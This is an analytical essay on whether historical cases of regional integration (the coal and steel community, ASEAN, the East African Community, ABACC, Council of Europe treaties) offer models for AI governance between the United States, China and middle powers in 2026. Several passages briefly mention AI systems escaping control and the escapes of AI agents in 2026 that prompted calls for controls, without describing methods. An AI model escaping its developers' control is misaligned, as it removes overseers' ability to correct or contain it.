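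A state that joins the convention has to ensure that AI systems, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates and ensure that, where appropriate, people know they are dealing with an AI system. It also has to assess risks repeatedly and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each state decides which laws to use to meet these obligations. The convention creates no court of its own. States report to a conference of the parties, and each must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance.

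These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state may apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". This choice was one of the most disputed points in the negotiations, and the United States was among the governments that did not want the treaty to bind companies directly. Because private companies build most frontier AI, a government could join without changing much for its leading developers.

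A state also doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. National defence is outside the convention's scope. Research and development is mostly exempt until someone makes a system available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights.

The convention's first ten signatories in September 2024 included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, as Irish Tech News reported. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. Signing does not make a state apply the convention, which takes effect about three months after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but it counts only towards the total of five because it is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty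 Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no date on which the convention takes effect for the EU, so the convention apparently still had no legal force in late 2026. Some governments have already made clear that they mean to treat companies lightly. Ukraine, for example, declared in May 2025 that it would take the "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

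The convention shares some principles with the EU's AI Act, but a country that ratifies it does not acquire the Act's fines, its model evaluations or anything like the AI Office. According to Eunews, Ursula von der Leyen wrote when the EU signed the convention that the Act "goes global", but this overstated the convention's effect. Still, the convention could become binding law, which the Paris Call of November 2026 was not designed to become.

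#### The cybercrime treaty

An earlier Council of Europe treaty gives a better idea of how far this one might spread. The Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest in 2001 and took effect in 2004. The United States, which had helped to draft it, ratified it in 2006. By 2025 it had about 80 parties from every part of the world. They had practical reasons to join, because the treaty helps police obtain electronic evidence from other countries.

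Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 but refused to join its Budapest Convention on cybercrime, objecting to a provision that lets investigators reach some data stored abroad without asking the government there. China also stayed out. Both countries backed a separate United Nations treaty, whose rules they could help write, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024.

The AI convention started with the same strength, since the United States was involved from the beginning. But it is less useful to its members, because it offers nothing as concrete as evidence for a criminal trial. And the Trump administration, which objects to foreign limits on American AI, is unlikely to ask the Senate to ratify a treaty signed under President Biden.

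Even if China wanted to join the convention, it would need an invitation from the Council of Europe, as does any country that took no part in the drafting. The Council can issue one only after the convention has taken effect and all the existing parties have agreed. China would therefore need the approval of Europe's democracies to adopt their rules on human rights and democracy. It might more readily accept a treaty on containing dangerous models, but a European human rights organisation would be an odd place to negotiate one.

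### ASEAN's consensus and its AI guide

ASEAN requires much less of its members. Indonesia carried out raids and sabotage against Malaysia from 1963 to 1966, in a campaign known as Konfrontasi, or confrontation. Both countries joined the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand in founding ASEAN in August 1967, only a year after making peace. The founders signed a short declaration that created no court, parliament or common executive. They decided by consensus and stayed out of each other's domestic affairs, and the ASEAN Charter of 2007 kept both principles.

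Indonesia and Malaysia have not fought since, but ASEAN deserves only part of the credit. General Suharto had taken power from President Sukarno and ended the confrontation before ASEAN existed. As with Argentina and Brazil, the political change came first and the institution helped to sustain it. ASEAN got ministers and officials into the habit of meeting, and it let Indonesia, by far the largest member, reassure its neighbours without submitting to a higher authority.

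In February 2024 ASEAN's digital ministers applied the same method to AI when they published the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The guide sets out seven principles, such as transparency, fairness and human-centricity, and gives companies advice that closely follows an earlier framework from Singapore. For example, it advises companies to decide how much human involvement a system needs based on the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause. A person might have to approve each medical diagnosis, while an online shop could let its system recommend products unsupervised. A second guide, published in 2025, covers generative AI, including testing, incident reporting and tracing the origin of content. That year the members also agreed to set up an AI safety network to share expertise.

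The guides are voluntary, and the first covers only non-military commercial uses. EU officials had toured Asia in 2023 to encourage governments to adopt binding rules like the EU's. ASEAN as a group declined, although Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025. The two approaches can coexist because the guides leave each country free to adopt stricter rules.

#### Why powers that reject courts might prefer it

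The argument for the ASEAN model is that the United States and China might accept it. The United States stopped accepting the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. China rejected a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea in 2016. A treaty that depended on a court would probably lose both countries. Greenspon describes a trade-off between deep obligations and a wide, varied membership, which organisations rarely combine. The paper suggests arranging commitments in levels, so that everyone accepts a minimum and smaller groups go further, as members of the World Trade Organization do.

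The United States and China have already reached one agreement on AI in roughly this style. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side accepted inspections or penalties. They could similarly agree to warn each other when an AI system escapes, since each would want to hear quickly about an escape in the other country. Informal cooperation can also lead to firmer commitments. After years of talks, Indonesia and Malaysia took a dispute over two small islands to the International Court of Justice and accepted its 2002 ruling in Malaysia's favor.

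The objection is that ASEAN's rules do not restrain a member determined to break them. After the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, its commander agreed with other ASEAN leaders on five steps towards peace, then largely ignored them. In July 2025 Thailand and Cambodia, both ASEAN members, fought for five days along their border. Malaysia, which was chairing ASEAN, hosted the talks that produced a ceasefire, but President Trump had also put pressure on both countries by threatening to hold up trade deals with them. The fighting resumed in December.

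This objection is decisive for any AI rule that a government could gain a lot by secretly breaking, such as a limit on training runs. It matters less for arrangements that each side has its own reasons to keep, which may include warnings about accidents. Requiring consensus is another weakness, because the most reluctant member sets the pace. If the United States and China had to approve every change to a common AI rule, they might update it too slowly to keep up with the technology.

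#### A regional treaty that both powers signed

ASEAN has nonetheless persuaded both China and the United States to join a treaty that neither had helped to write, which the single market and the Council of Europe have not done. In the 1976 Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, ASEAN's members promised not to interfere in each other's affairs and to settle disputes peacefully. They later opened the treaty to other countries, and China joined in 2003 and the United States in 2009. ASEAN gave outsiders a reason to join by making it a condition for attending the East Asia Summit, an annual meeting of leaders that began in 2005.

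Middle powers could try this with AI by sharing incident reports and test results among themselves and admitting any government that accepted a short set of common rules. Membership would have to be valuable to attract the United States and China, which probably know more about frontier models than the members do.

ASEAN's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation spread widely partly because it required little of the countries that joined. Its council for settling disputes has never met. In 2012, nine years after joining the treaty and promising to settle disputes peacefully, China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines also claims.

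## What the cases required, and whether AI rivals meet those conditions

### Why European states integrated

Scholars have disagreed since the 1950s about why six European governments gave up some of their power. The dispute matters for AI because AI rivals can expect a similar result only if the cause that mattered in Europe is present again.

The American political scientist Ernst Haas gave the first full answer in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the coal and steel community's early years. As Alter and Steinberg summarise it, companies, unions and workers that benefited from the community would come to see their future as tied to its success and would support it. Other industries would ask for the same treatment, and loyalties would shift from national capitals to the new centre. This is the theory behind spillover, and it doesn't require governments to want a united Europe at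 the start.

Coal and steel was a poor example of the theory. The fairest test came in the 1980s, when the Commission managed much of the steel industry and bargained over quotas with Eurofer, a strong European association of steelmakers. Many observers expected this to lead to more integration, but in the next slump governments refused to let the Commission act, although companies in several countries asked for its help. Alter and Steinberg conclude that there was "no constituency for integration per se", only groups for or against particular policies.

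If Haas was right, governments could start with a small joint body that tests AI models, and the companies that used it would press for further cooperation. Companies might well like a single test that many countries accept, but they would have little reason to press for the limits rivals need most, which are limits on the models companies can build.

In *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992), the British historian Alan Milward argued that post-war governments integrated to save themselves. In his account, they had promised their voters jobs, welfare and secure farm incomes, and used common institutions where they could not keep these promises alone. Belgium's coal mines, for example, could not compete on price. The coal and steel community supported them with a levy on cheaper German and Dutch coal, which gave the Belgian government time to close mines gradually.

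In Milward's view, governments pool a power when they can no longer use it effectively on their own. No country can protect itself on its own from an AI system that escapes abroad, so governments may be able to agree on rules for containment and incident reports. His theory also suggests that middle powers will pool their AI resources before the United States does, because the United States can still get most of what it wants from AI by itself.

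Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, treats integration as a series of bargains between national interests, mostly commercial ones. *The Choice for Europe* (1998) covers five of them, from the Treaty of Rome to the Maastricht Treaty. The governments that needed a deal least got the best terms, and they set up supranational bodies mainly to make their promises to each other credible. His account begins in 1955, after France and Germany had taken the hardest step from enemies to partners, so it is more useful for understanding the bargaining that followed than that first step. His account implies that the terms of an AI agreement would favour the United States, which has about seven times as much compute as China, and that China would sign only if it still preferred the agreement to the AI race.

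Other scholars point to causes outside the six. The historian Geir Lundestad stresses the power of the United States, which paid for much of Europe's reconstruction, pressed for integration and kept troops in Germany, making German recovery safe for neighbouring countries. Sebastian Rosato argues in *Europe United* (2011) that France and West Germany combined because neither could stand up to the Soviet Union alone, and that they shared control so that neither would dominate the other. No state is strong enough to protect the United States and China from each other, and they have no common enemy unless AI becomes one.

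Outside pressure also kept members using the coal and steel community after the fear of Germany had faded. When the United States wanted Europe to send it less steel in the 1960s, the members negotiated as a bloc. Alter and Steinberg presume the members feared retaliation that might hit them all. Middle powers might bargain together over access to American AI models for the same reason.

These theories partly answer different questions. American protection and fear of the Soviet Union probably best explain why France could risk a deal with Germany in 1950. Milward and Moravcsik better explain what the deals contained, and Haas better explains the later growth of European law, which companies and judges took further than governments had planned. The United States and China have yet to risk a first deal of this kind, so the security explanations, which are the least encouraging, matter most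 for them.

### The cases compared by condition

The table compares six schemes that governments set up, or tried to set up, with neighbours they had reason to distrust or compete with. One of them, the East African Community of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, collapsed in 1977. The table omits CERN and Airbus because their members wanted to catch up with other countries, not restrain each other. The entries are rough judgements.

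| Condition | Coal and steel (1951) | Defence community (1952) | Euratom (1957) | ASEAN (1967) | East African Community (1967) | ABACC (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry already settled | By Germany's defeat | By Germany's defeat | Mostly | Yes, in 1966 | No major rivalry at first | Yes, from 1979 |
| Outside guarantor | United States | United States | United States | None formally | None | None, but pressure from nuclear exporters |
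| Rough parity | Yes | In size, not in arms | Except in weapons research | No, Indonesia far larger | No, Kenya far ahead in industry | Yes |
| Number of members | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Compatible governments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Less and less | Yes, from 1985 |
| Countable resource | Coal and steel | Troops | Nuclear material | None pooled | Trains, aircraft, ports | Nuclear material |
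| Firms that can be bound | On paper | Hardly relevant | Yes | Not attempted | Yes, jointly owned | Yes, mostly state-owned |
| Shared threat | Soviet Union | Soviet Union, less feared by 1954 | Soviet Union, energy shortage | Communist insurgency | None | None |
| Years from first step to start | Under 3 | Nearly 4, then rejected | Under 3 | About 1 | Inherited from British rule | Almost 12 |
| Result | Lasted 50 years | Never began | Inspection survives | Survives, with few obligations | Collapsed in 1977 | Survives |

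The most consistent pattern is that members settled their main dispute, or a war settled it for them, before they founded the institution. None of these institutions ended an ongoing conflict between its founders. An outside guarantor seems less essential, since ASEAN and ABACC did without one. But ASEAN required little of its members, and ABACC had the IAEA's backing.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee an agreement. The European Defence Community had the same six members, American support and common enemy as the European Coal and Steel Community, but it failed. The main difference was that its members would have pooled their armies instead of an industry. By the same logic, the United States and China might share reports of AI accidents but refuse to share models, however good their relations were.

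### The East African Community and the bias towards successes

People who look for models tend to choose institutions that still exist, which can mislead them about why those institutions succeeded. To learn whether a condition helps, a researcher has to look at failures too. If nine out of ten successful institutions began with only a few members, but so did nine out of ten failures, that would be no reason to keep an AI agreement small.

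By the standards of Haas's theory, the East African Community should have succeeded. Kenya and Uganda had shared a customs union since 1917, and Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) joined in the 1920s. Under British rule the three territories also shared a currency, a railway and a postal service. When they signed their treaty in 1967, they were in some ways more integrated than the six European states had been in 1951. Joint corporations ran the railways, harbours, post and airline.

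But Kenya had most of the industry and sold its partners much more than it bought from them. The treaty let Tanzania and Uganda tax some Kenyan goods to protect new factories of their own, but the trade imbalance remained. The governments' economic policies also diverged, with Kenya favouring private business while Tanzania turned to socialism. In January 1971 Idi Amin seized power in Uganda, and Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused to meet him. The community's highest body, which consisted of the three presidents and needed all of them to agree, never met again.

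Officials kept the common services going for several years, while governments increasingly held back money they owed to the joint corporations. In early 1977 the shared airline broke up, Kenya founded its own, and Tanzania closed its border with Kenya. The community ended that summer, when members could not agree on a budget. The next year Uganda invaded Tanzania, whose army then overthrew Amin. The three countries did not sign a new treaty until 1999.

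The community collapsed even though it had few members, countable assets and jointly controlled companies. It lacked parity among its members, a common threat and an outsider with reason to hold it together, though a single case cannot show which of these it needed most. The case does show that an institution is vulnerable when its decisions depend on national leaders meeting in person. A US-China council in which each side had a veto would have the same weakness.

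Failed plans are even easier to overlook. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) discusses Waqar Zaidi's history of the people who wanted to put aviation under international control between the 1920s and the 1940s. They thought aircraft were too dangerous for national governments and too international for national rules, much as some people now think about AI. Several proposed an international air force. The UN Charter of 1945 only committed members to negotiate agreements to put national forces at the Security Council's disposal, and they have never concluded one.

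Haas came to doubt his own theory. In the 1960s, de Gaulle's boycott of the Council showed that one determined leader could halt integration, however much business liked it, and Haas admitted that he had underestimated such leaders. In 1975 he wrote that regional integration theory was obsolete in Western Europe and becoming so elsewhere. He thought that governments now faced interconnected problems that crossed regional boundaries, and that they dealt with them through many overlapping arrangements instead of moving steadily towards union, though he did not think European cooperation had failed. AI fits this later view better, since its best models come from the United States and China, its best chips from Taiwan, and the machines that make those chips from the Netherlands.

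### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China clearly meet only one of the conditions in the table, a small number of parties, and partly meet several others.

The rivalry between the United States and China is calmer than it was but far from settled. President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expected to meet again in Miami in December. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two countries have a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of trade. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". But the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough*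 (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) pointed to new American restrictions on AI chips as a test of the truce.

Argentina and Brazil could settle their dam dispute by agreeing on water levels, but the dispute over Taiwan has no such compromise. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng that the two governments might build mutual trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade. Haas had a similar hope. This approach may increase farm trade, but the history of the dam suggests that contact on easier matters achieves little while the main dispute lasts.

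The truce also depends heavily on two people. Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". His party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, which makes the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty needs seem less likely.

The two governments have gone further on AI than in their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in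 military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer studies each target or approves a list of hundreds of targets that a program has drawn up. The incident channel is more useful because it serves both governments' interests, but none of these agreements lets either side check what the other is doing.

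Whether the United States and China are near parity depends on the measure. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and the United States more than seven tenths. Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. The two countries are closer in the models they produce. The same paper reports 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones in 2025, and it describes the best Chinese open models as near the frontier. This mixture makes agreement harder. China would not want to freeze such a large gap in compute, and Americans who think compute will decide the race would not want to give up their advantage.

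The United States and China have very different systems of government, but that may matter less than it seems. Military rulers in Argentina and Brazil settled the dam dispute, and Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees some convergence between the two systems. Both governments use facial recognition and merge official data on a scale that the EU's AI Act tries to limit. But similar surveillance practices are a weak basis for an inspection agreement, because inspection requires governments to open their own secret sites.

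The two governments also approach AI rules differently. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan is subtitled "Winning the Race", and a government that expects to win has less reason to accept an agreement that leaves neither country ahead. Werbach thinks that China's leaders treat AI more as a means of economic development than as a race with a finish line, which might make it easier for them to accept a limit on the most advanced systems.

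Both countries have shown that, when they want to, they can control their companies more than the High Authority could ever control a steelmaker. In June 2026 the American government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Brookings recounts that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. China forced its technology companies to restructure between 2020 and 2023, and Alibaba split into six units.

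But short, sharp orders are easier than lasting limits. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and they would lobby hard against any agreement that left their data centres idle. The chips can be counted, at least in the largest data centres, but smuggling and better algorithms make the count less useful each year.

Neither the United States nor China wants an AI system to act in ways its developers did not intend. Werbach compares this shared threat to accidental nuclear war, which the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent. He adds that intelligence services value many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws or persuading people to become spies, and that neither side is likely to give them up. Each country therefore fears the other's deliberate use of AI more than the accidents both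 want to prevent.

AI rivals may also have too little time. Even the coal and steel community, with American help, took almost three years to open its first market. ABACC took almost twelve years to create, and most of those years were taken up by political changes that negotiators could not have sped up.

### Middle powers among themselves

Middle powers meet more of the conditions. Most are democracies, few fear attack from one another, and none has a lead that the others could not accept. They also share the worry that an American decision could cut any of them off from AI models overnight, even if it was aimed at someone else. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June was a reminder of that risk.

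Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should pool the work that needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, while each keeps control over how it uses the results. It suggests concentrating on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Members would get access to shared facilities in return for their contributions, and a supermajority would decide on large allocations so that no single government could block them.

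The obstacles are less dramatic than those between the United States and China, but they have caused many European projects to fail. Governments disagree about where to build data centres, whose company will lead and who will pay. Japan and South Korea have unresolved concerns about trust and technology transfer. The proposed effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that the most plausible European and national sources can supply only tens of billions.

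Public purchasing might fill part of the gap. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. If they committed 1% of that to jointly developed AI, companies would have €20 billion in orders each year, twice the public money on offer for the EU's gigafactories. Governments would not need a new tax or treaty. Firm orders also helped Airbus succeed. But a hospital in Lyon would have to buy a Korean or German system even when an American one was better or cheaper.

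In any case, the middle powers would have only limited independence from the United States. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is building models for robots and industry, and Brookings proposes it as the starting point for a joint effort. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which the United States can restrict through its export rules. Noetra's main models are due around 2028 and 2030, and the first EU gigafactories are due in 2028. These schedules are reasonable for an industrial project, but they would leave the middle powers dependent during the years when many people expect AI to change most.

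### Pax Silica and the search for a guarantor

In 1950 European integration depended on outside support from the United States. The closest thing to an American-led scheme for AI in 2026 is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. According to the American technology think tank ITIF (2026), the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 parties had signed by August 2026.

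The language used to describe Pax Silica echoes the Schuman Declaration. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* called it the first time that countries had organised around compute, silicon, minerals and energy as "shared strategic assets". But each member keeps control of its own assets and promises to coordinate, whereas the six founders of the European Coal and Steel Community shared control over coal and steel.

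The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). France had at first opposed this. By November the United States wanted to turn the initiative into a wider pact on economic security. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the American use of the word "superintelligence" and to the risk to their freedom to regulate. A few days later the United States and nine partners signed a new declaration in San Francisco, a small group compared with the 25 signatories the initiative had in the summer. The declaration set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

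American support is also much smaller than it was after the war. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed fund of $250 million and says it is unclear how governments would finance and supervise it. The American loan to the High Authority in 1954 would be worth about $1.2 billion today, and even that loan was small compared with the Marshall Plan's roughly $13 billion.

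American attitudes to European unity have changed even more. Acheson urged France to take the lead because he thought a united western Europe would serve American interests. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* interprets the current US National Security Strategy as favoring a fragmented Europe because it would be easier to manage. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, suggests a similar attitude. According to Brookings, the letter says governments cannot combine participation in Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was probably the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. But the letter does not name China, and the wording could cover a joint project between Europe and Japan. The draft is undated, and Reuters could not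 establish whether it would be sent.

The United States also had its own interests in 1950. It wanted German steel and soldiers for the Cold War, and its pressure over the European Defence Community annoyed the French parliament. It could still reassure France and Germany because it was not competing with them for control of the Ruhr and had no seat in the new institutions. In AI, the United States is the strongest competitor. France needed protection from Germany in 1950, but many middle powers now want protection from the United States' own decisions, and American strength cannot provide that.

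The United States could still act as a guarantor among its own allies. It might reassure Japan and South Korea about sharing technology with each other, or promise steady access to chips to any group that adopted common safety rules. A later administration might see more value in this. In an agreement that included China, the United States would itself be a party, and nobody else could act as guarantor the way it did in 1950.

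### Whole institutions or single functions

Some writers think that whole models can transfer. The forum proposal for a compute organisation gives almost every organ of the coal and steel community a counterpart, and Brookings draws similar parallels with Airbus. It says Airbus had a company, a balance sheet and customers with binding orders, whereas Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product for which any one party was responsible. Supporters can point out that the parts of an institution depend on each other. Airbus's launch orders would have been useless without a company to deliver the aircraft. This argument is stronger for Airbus, because middle powers today resemble its founders, and weaker for the coal and steel community, whose parts also depended on American protection that no treaty can copy.

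A more cautious group would borrow only the functions of existing institutions. Microsoft invited experts on these institutions to a workshop in October 2023 and published their case studies in *Global Governance* (2024). The studies cover civil aviation, nuclear energy, climate science, finance and CERN. The company concluded that people should spend less time asking which institution AI governance should resemble and more time asking which functions it needs. It lists four: managing the gravest risks, setting common standards, building scientific agreement, and widening access to resources such as compute.

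Regional integration gives this view some support. Euratom's supply agency lost most of its purpose, but Euratom's inspectors are still at work. ABACC has lasted with a single function. Microsoft also has a sensible reason for avoiding grand designs, since it was easier to win support for formal treaties at the end of the Second World War than it is today.

But a function that works in one institution may rely on a power that the list leaves out. Governments follow the rules of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, partly because banks become wary of any country on its blacklist. Airlines accept international safety standards because they need to land abroad. An AI body that set standards without similar pressure to comply might achieve little beyond producing good documents. Microsoft would also be subject to the new rules, and common standards would burden it far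 less than giving up control of its chips. All of Microsoft's case studies are of institutions that survived.

Defenders of the functional approach can reply that powers may come later, as the IAEA's did, though that took decades.

In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the Chinese legal researcher Jianyun Huang considers what form China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization should take. Huang's design combines treaty-based inspection modelled on the IAEA, expert committees like those of the bodies that set aviation and telecommunications standards, and joint projects in the style of CERN, such as a shared testing facility. Civil society groups would advise the organization. States would first sign a general convention, then add stricter protocols as they came to agree on them.

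Huang borrows a rule from international aviation that has received too little attention. A country that departs from a standard must notify the other members of the difference. It can then stay in the system without complying in full, and the others can see where the gaps are. An AI agreement could use the same rule for model testing, and even the United States and China might accept it.

The design's main weakness is that the organisation would govern only civilian AI and leave military uses to separate treaties, just as Euratom left out France's nuclear weapons. It would also give every state an equal vote in its main assembly. That appeals to developing countries, but the United States would have no more say than countries with no AI industry, in an organisation that America's main rival proposed.

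Huang replies to doubts about political will by arguing that the problem is structural. Governments fail to cooperate because each gains by leaving the burden to others, and an institution changes this by supplying information and making promises more credible. This explains well why states that want an agreement might still fail to reach one, but it applies less to a government that does not want one. The East African Community shows that elaborate common structures do not keep members together once their governments have turned against each other.

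### Wartime coalitions and political will

MIRI, whose draft treaty would halt the development of superintelligent AI, prefers to draw its precedents from war. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) lists alliances between rivals who faced a more urgent enemy. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, and Russia and Japan were on the same side in the First World War nine years after fighting each other. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. The United States and Iran both fought Islamic State in Iraq.

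The comparison suggests that the United States and China would not have to settle their rivalry first, which is the condition they are furthest from meeting. None of these allies had settled theirs, and several resumed it afterwards. The comparison also makes the cost of a halt look less unusual. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40% of American GDP in a year, and a pause in AI development would cost much less. MIRI thinks the two powers would accept such a cost if at least one was fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other had serious doubts about its safety.

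MIRI concedes that the danger from AI may not seem clear, external or possible to defeat. The biggest problem is that it may not seem external. Persia was an enemy whether or not Sparta trusted Athens, but superintelligence will exist only if someone builds it, and the most likely builders are the proposed allies. They would have to watch each other as closely as the threat, whereas wartime allies seldom needed inspectors because they could see whether their partners were fighting.

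By MIRI's own dates, none of the coalitions it lists lasted longer than about ten years, while the halt it wants might last for decades. Like lists of successful institutions, MIRI's list also leaves out failures. Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an alliance against Hitler in the summer of 1939, although all three regarded him as dangerous. Stalin made a pact with Germany instead and joined the Allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

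MIRI's best answer is that the wartime coalition explains why governments would accept the sacrifices of a halt, and that its draft treaty deals with mistrust through a separate inspection system. It also argues that allies often plan for peace during the war, as they did when they designed a new financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944. An AI coalition could likewise use the halt to prepare the institutions and research needed to end it. The comparison is therefore more useful for explaining motives than for designing an agreement, and the motive depends on leaders believing in a danger that has not yet materialized.

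Chesterman doubts that AI rivals meet these conditions. He argued for an international AI agency in 2021, but by 2025 he saw "no appetite" among governments for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact that UN members adopted in 2024 did not mention an agency. In 1953, when Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA, people knew what atomic bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but AI has produced no comparable evidence of harm. Chesterman also thinks that the technology companies that could restrain AI have no interest in doing so, and that users, who do have an interest in restraint, have little leverage.

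Events since Chesterman wrote have weakened his argument but not refuted it. Governments are clearly more worried after the escapes of AI agents in 2026 and the calls for controls that autumn. But the American government still has not accepted common rules, and the harm so far is far less than at Hiroshima.

Political will can also appear faster than Chesterman's account suggests. He fears that institutions that might have prevented the first real AI emergency will be created only in time for the second, or not even then. That is a reason to prepare designs before anyone wants them. Schuman had no position for the London meeting, but Monnet had written his memorandum a week before it.
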